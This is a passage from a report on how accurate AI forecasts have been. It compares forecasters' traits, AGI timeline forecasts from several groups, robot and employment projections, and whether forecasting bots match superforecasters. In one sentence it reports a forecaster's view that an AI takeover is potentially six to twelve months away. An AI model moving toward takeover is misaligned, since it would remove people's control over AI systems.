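Whether knowledge helps a forecaster may depend on feedback. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters get this kind of feedback on next year's benchmark scores but not on the date of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that the results of steady work are easier to predict than a new insight, and give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. AI has since weakened that distinction, because thousands of agents can try and check ideas, which turns part of the search for an insight into steady work.

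### Separating capability from deployment

Wise found that people predicted the effects of new technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. Hinton's prediction about radiologists fits this pattern, since it went wrong partly because reading scans is only part of their job. Forecasters should be able to avoid that mistake by asking separately what a machine will be able to do and how widely people will use it.

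Nobody has compared forecasters who separate capability from deployment with forecasters who don't. The best-known evidence that AI researchers make this distinction is also weaker than it looks. In the 2023 survey, they put the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform humans at every task, a gap that Sarma and colleagues link to deployment. But *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the labour question asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is a question about capability.

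*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that Katja Grace, who led the survey, originally meant "task" to include whole occupations. Machines that could do every task would then be able to do every occupation, so the date for tasks should have been the later one. Instead, the researchers surveyed put occupations later by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. They may have thought about deployment when they read "occupation", or given inconsistent answers.

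### Money or reputation at stake

Forecasters probably try harder to be right when they lose something by being wrong. Muehlhauser notes that most long-range forecasting projects gave them little reason to try, because nobody had a concrete plan to check the forecasts.

The results from AI don't show a clear benefit from paying forecasters. Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy, but they predicted benchmark results less accurately than Metaculus users. Manifold's traders, who bet play money, made the most accurate group forecast about the Millennium problems. These groups answered at different times, and Hypermind's prizes were small, so the comparison can't show that money is useless.

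In a later column about Tetlock's research, Kay reports that more famous experts made worse predictions, and that people consulted bad forecasters more often than good ones. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that most people in the media don't want pundits who keep adding "on the other hand". Fame may therefore attract overconfident people rather than make people overconfident.

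AI Impacts found signs of a similar effect in AI. It compared public statements with surveys of roughly similar people, who gave dates about a decade later. The gap was 11 years for AI researchers, but one group of AGI researchers gave almost the same date in interviews as in public. Public dates may be earlier because people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them.

Company leaders such as Musk can profit from a forecast that investors believe, even if it is wrong, whereas someone who bets on a forecast wins only if it is right.

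### Precise wording

Precise forecasts are easier to score, but there is little evidence that they are more likely to be right. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but came true about as often. Researchers also have trouble measuring the accuracy of vague forecasts. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts they considered clear enough to assess, and the ones they dropped may have been more or less accurate than the ones they verified.

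Even precise questions can get different answers depending on how they are phrased. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the median was 20 years. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and the median was 30%. Had the two groups' answers been consistent, the second median would have been about 50%. Adamczewski reports that asking for a probability at a fixed date systematically produces later forecasts. Anyone who wants to know what experts believe should therefore ask both ways.

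### Did any trait help with both software and robots?

No trait has clearly predicted accuracy in both fields:

| Explanation | Evidence overall | AI software | Robots and driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following measured trends | Fairly strong | Helped when the trend was the right one | Little evidence; few comparable measures |
| Short time range | Fairly strong | Helped company leaders | Did not save Musk's one-year robotaxi promise |
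| General forecasting skill | Moderate | Failed in 2022, did better in 2026 | Little tested |
| No single big idea | Moderate, all from politics | Untested | Untested |
| Knowledge of AI | Mixed | Helped with benchmarks, not unsolved mathematics | Did not prevent dates that were too early |
| Separating capability from deployment | Weak | Supported by cases such as Hinton's | Individual cases only |
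| Money or reputation at stake | Weak | No clear benefit | Carmakers did badly despite large stakes |
| Precise wording | Very weak | Helps with scoring | Helps with scoring |

The 2016 survey of AI researchers is a useful test of whether knowledge made forecasters accurate, because the same group predicted dates that were too late for writing essays and simple programs but too early for folding laundry. The errors didn't split perfectly between software and robotics, since the researchers' date for the video game Angry Birds was also too early.

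People's general attitude to technology explains more of the difference in accuracy. Enthusiasts were mostly more accurate about software, which happened to progress quickly, and sceptics about robots, which happened to progress slowly. But neither group was reliable even in the field where it did better. Brooks, a sceptic, expected a driverless taxi service much later than it came, and Musk, an enthusiast, was too early about both robotaxis and AI smarter than any human.

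The subject of a forecast may matter more than who makes it. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been about equally confident in all their forecasts, but the ones about computers and communication were far more accurate than the rest. Robots may not be among the harder subjects, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots, taken together, were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. They could not explain why, and the forecasts about robots alone could still have been poor.

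## What does the record suggest about today's lay and expert forecasts?

In recent years forecasters have mostly put software milestones too late and robot milestones too early. To correct a forecast made today, a reader needs to know which kind of milestone it predicts. That can be difficult, because many of the best-known forecasts of 2026 combine several kinds under names like "AGI" or "superhuman AI".

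### The main open forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

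The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' forecasts imply an even chance of AGI by around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

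The AI 2027 team expects far faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

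These dates are more than twenty years earlier than the panel's, and different definitions don't explain the gap. The earlier dates are for beating top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder in most respects than the panel's milestone of beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. The panel does require a product on sale at a reasonable price, and it answered six months earlier, but neither difference seems enough to account for the gap.

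Other forecasters fall between the two. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Their definition, unlike the panel's, includes a physical task for a robot, so one would expect their date to be later.

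The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November forecasts went slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet because he was too cautious, now sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Because the takeover is only "potential", a year without one wouldn't prove Christiano wrong.

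Forecasts about robots extend further into the future. Bank of America expects three billion humanoid robots by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). Metaculus users expected household robots that can do various chores to arrive in mid-2032, as Bouchard (2025) notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

| Who and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
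|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AI passes four tests, one with a robot | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
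| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Household robots do various chores | Mid-2032 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | 20% by the end of 2030 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | Change in US white-collar employment | 2% growth by 2030 |
| Bank of America, 2026 | Three billion humanoid robots | 2060 |

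### How much the public and the experts expect AI to matter

The panel also forecasts how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave on average a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10, which adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The total for superforecasters was about 66%.

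The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. These are the average levels that each group expected:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most, though nobody can check until at least 2040 whether they are now right. The public hardly changed its forecasts, even though it had already expected the slowest progress on most questions and AI repeatedly progressed faster than forecast during that period.

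The public doesn't expect AI to have smaller effects in every respect, however. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. It also found that 17% of the adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over that period, compared with 56% of the experts.

On a similar question, 57.5% of the panel's experts and 42% of its public members expected a positive effect. The experts' share is almost the same as in Pew's survey, but the public's is 25 points higher. Many of the panel's public members had taken an active part in earlier research, and the two surveys offered different answer choices, so it is hard to say which figure better represents the country. Neither can be scored for accuracy, because people will still disagree in twenty years about whether the effect was positive.

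### Which way to correct each kind of forecast

Over periods of a year or two, software has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. Their largest errors were about fivefold, on MATH and FrontierMath. But they also overestimated some scores, such as those on SWE-bench Verified. This record suggests that progress will beat today's median forecast, though not necessarily on every test.

Forecasts about physical robots need to be moved later instead. Google's promise of driverless rides had a timing ratio of 1.6, and South Korea's 2013 date for household robots has a ratio of at least 2.8. Applying the first ratio to the Metaculus forecast for household robots moves it from mid-2032 to 2036, and applying the second moves it to 2044 or later.

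Those dates may be too pessimistic. Both ratios come from promises by people who wanted the project to succeed, whereas Metaculus users aren't selling robots and already know how late driverless cars were. Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would arrive later than they did.

Even if better software suddenly made robots capable, companies would still need factories and parts to build them, whereas they can copy a program at once. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine humanoids that can do most manual work and for which demand is almost unlimited. If Bank of America is right about three billion humanoids and each lasts ten years, factories would have to make 300 million a year just to replace worn-out ones, about three times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now.

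The panel's forecast for driverless taxis depends on the same problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts expected these taxis to grow from 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. To reach 20%, their share would have to double about once a year for six years. Waymo's rides in California grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026, although growth would be fast enough for a while if rides kept pace with its plan to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027. The public's lower forecast could prove more accurate, even though its forecasts about software have been worse than the experts'.

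Economic forecasts about the use of AI need to be separated from those about employment, because use has grown quickly while the effects on employment have remained small. In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach the experts' figure and 12% a year to reach the public's. It had grown by roughly 40% in the previous 13 months. If growth continues at close to that rate, both forecasts will be too low, but 13 months is a short period from which to predict five years.

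Forecasters who expected little change in employment have been right so far. The panel's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued, so they expected AI to slow hiring without reducing the total number of jobs. Brooks argues that technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. Chatbots have spread much faster than electricity did, so his 50-year figure is a doubtful guide to AI, but his examples are still a good reason not to predict unemployment from high benchmark scores.

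General human-level AI is the hardest case because no forecast of it has come true and forecasters have erred in both directions. Simon, Good and others predicted it far too early, but recent forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted from about 50 years away to about five, even under definitions that include robotics.

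Scaling the panel's 24-year wait, from 2026 to 2050, by past ratios of actual to predicted waits gives very different dates. The date becomes 2031 if the experts are as wrong as Hypermind's forecasters were about MATH, and 2062 if they are as wrong as Turing was about his imitation game.

The correction for benchmarks is especially doubtful here because of how the panel defined AGI. A benchmark score is an average, so it can rise quickly while a system still fails at some tasks. The panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so the date of AGI depends on the last occupation that AI masters. Choosing the panel members with the best short-run records wouldn't obviously help either, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risks.

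### Why recent errors may not continue

Forecasters have seen the same results as everyone else and have adjusted their forecasts. If a superforecaster has already moved a date earlier because AI progressed faster than her last three forecasts, a reader who moves it earlier again for the same reason is counting the evidence twice. By the end of 2024, AI Digest's respondents were overestimating some benchmark results and underestimating others, and Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons turned out to be close.

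Lifland and his colleagues have revised their forecasts more than once. AI 2027 put the automation of programming in early 2027. By February 2026, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later.

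METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took these figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

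The evidence is less precise than the new dates suggest. METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. One can get the factor of 1.7 by raising the overall speed-up to the power 0.8:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. The team's own estimates include a case in which the factor was already 1.2 in May, so at the low end there might have been no further acceleration.

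Several of their methods nevertheless give similar dates. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try) gives the second half of 2027. Extending the growth in the speedup that staff report from AI gives mid-2028. This agreement somewhat supports the forecast, and following measured trends has the best record of any method. But these trends are short and partly self-reported, and the methods share some evidence.

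Mowshowitz points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration make a large difference to when something happens. Progress could slow if companies or governments limit it, or if computing power and research staff grow more slowly. It could accelerate further if AI takes over more of the research. No one can tell from the errors of 2022 to 2026 which of these will happen.

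### Questions that depend on what the panel says later

Another weakness of the panel's AGI question is that it resolves when more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists, rather than when an AI system passes a test. Forecasters therefore have to predict both how AI will progress and how the panel's future members will judge it. Those members might raise their standard as machines improve, or might agree that AGI exists before any system meets the definition. The institute has planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, so somebody would also have to keep the panel together for decades.

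The institute misreported the answers to an earlier question of this type. The question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute's report presented these figures as the chances of each scenario.

Bouchard, a critic, objected in a November 2025 online forum post that a share of the vote is not a probability. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%, though neither answer is close to the forecaster's real probability.

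The same problem arises with the scenarios, though they are less clear-cut than an eruption. An expert might think rapid progress is 40% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average vote she expects for "rapid" is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%, but the most likely single result is 10%. She could reasonably give either number, and a reader wouldn't know which one she meant.

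Connacher Murphy, who helped write the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He explained that having the panel decide the result lets the institute reward accurate answers even without an objective test. Another forum user, titotal, took up the criticism, and by early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids this particular mistake because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

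Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress, which might have led people to expect more. That scenario included household robots able to make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, about a year and a half before Metaculus users expected such robots. Murphy replied that people only had to choose the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

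A year later, the bigger problem seems to be that each scenario combines too many predictions. The slow one says that AI "rarely" produces new solutions to difficult problems, which is already false in mathematics, but the household robots it describes are still mostly demonstrations. A panel member in 2030 may have to weigh AI's results in mathematics against what household robots can do, and two members who agree on all the facts could vote differently.

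### Can AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters?

Asking an AI system for forecasts might improve them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

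Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts. The institute had to estimate how well they would have done on later questions, and it admits that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. An earlier model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and a model that copies a good market will score well without improving on it.

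Good Judgment's example of human superiority is much weaker. Before the US central bank cut interest rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, and the market put it in the low 90s. When the event happens, a forecast of 92% scores 0.006 on the Brier scale and a forecast of 100% scores 0, so one such event is almost no evidence of who is better.

Metaculus ran a fairer comparison in a tournament between January and April 2026. Ten of its best human forecasters and a team of top bots answered the same 99 questions at the same time, and the bots couldn't see the humans' forecasts. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in 2025. The human team still won narrowly, but the difference between the teams could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten humans beat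 every individual bot.

Forecasting bots seem to have nearly caught up with people on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has tested them this way on questions that take decades to resolve, and they may have some of the same weaknesses as people. Metaculus instructs its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", a habit that hurt superforecasters' predictions about AI.
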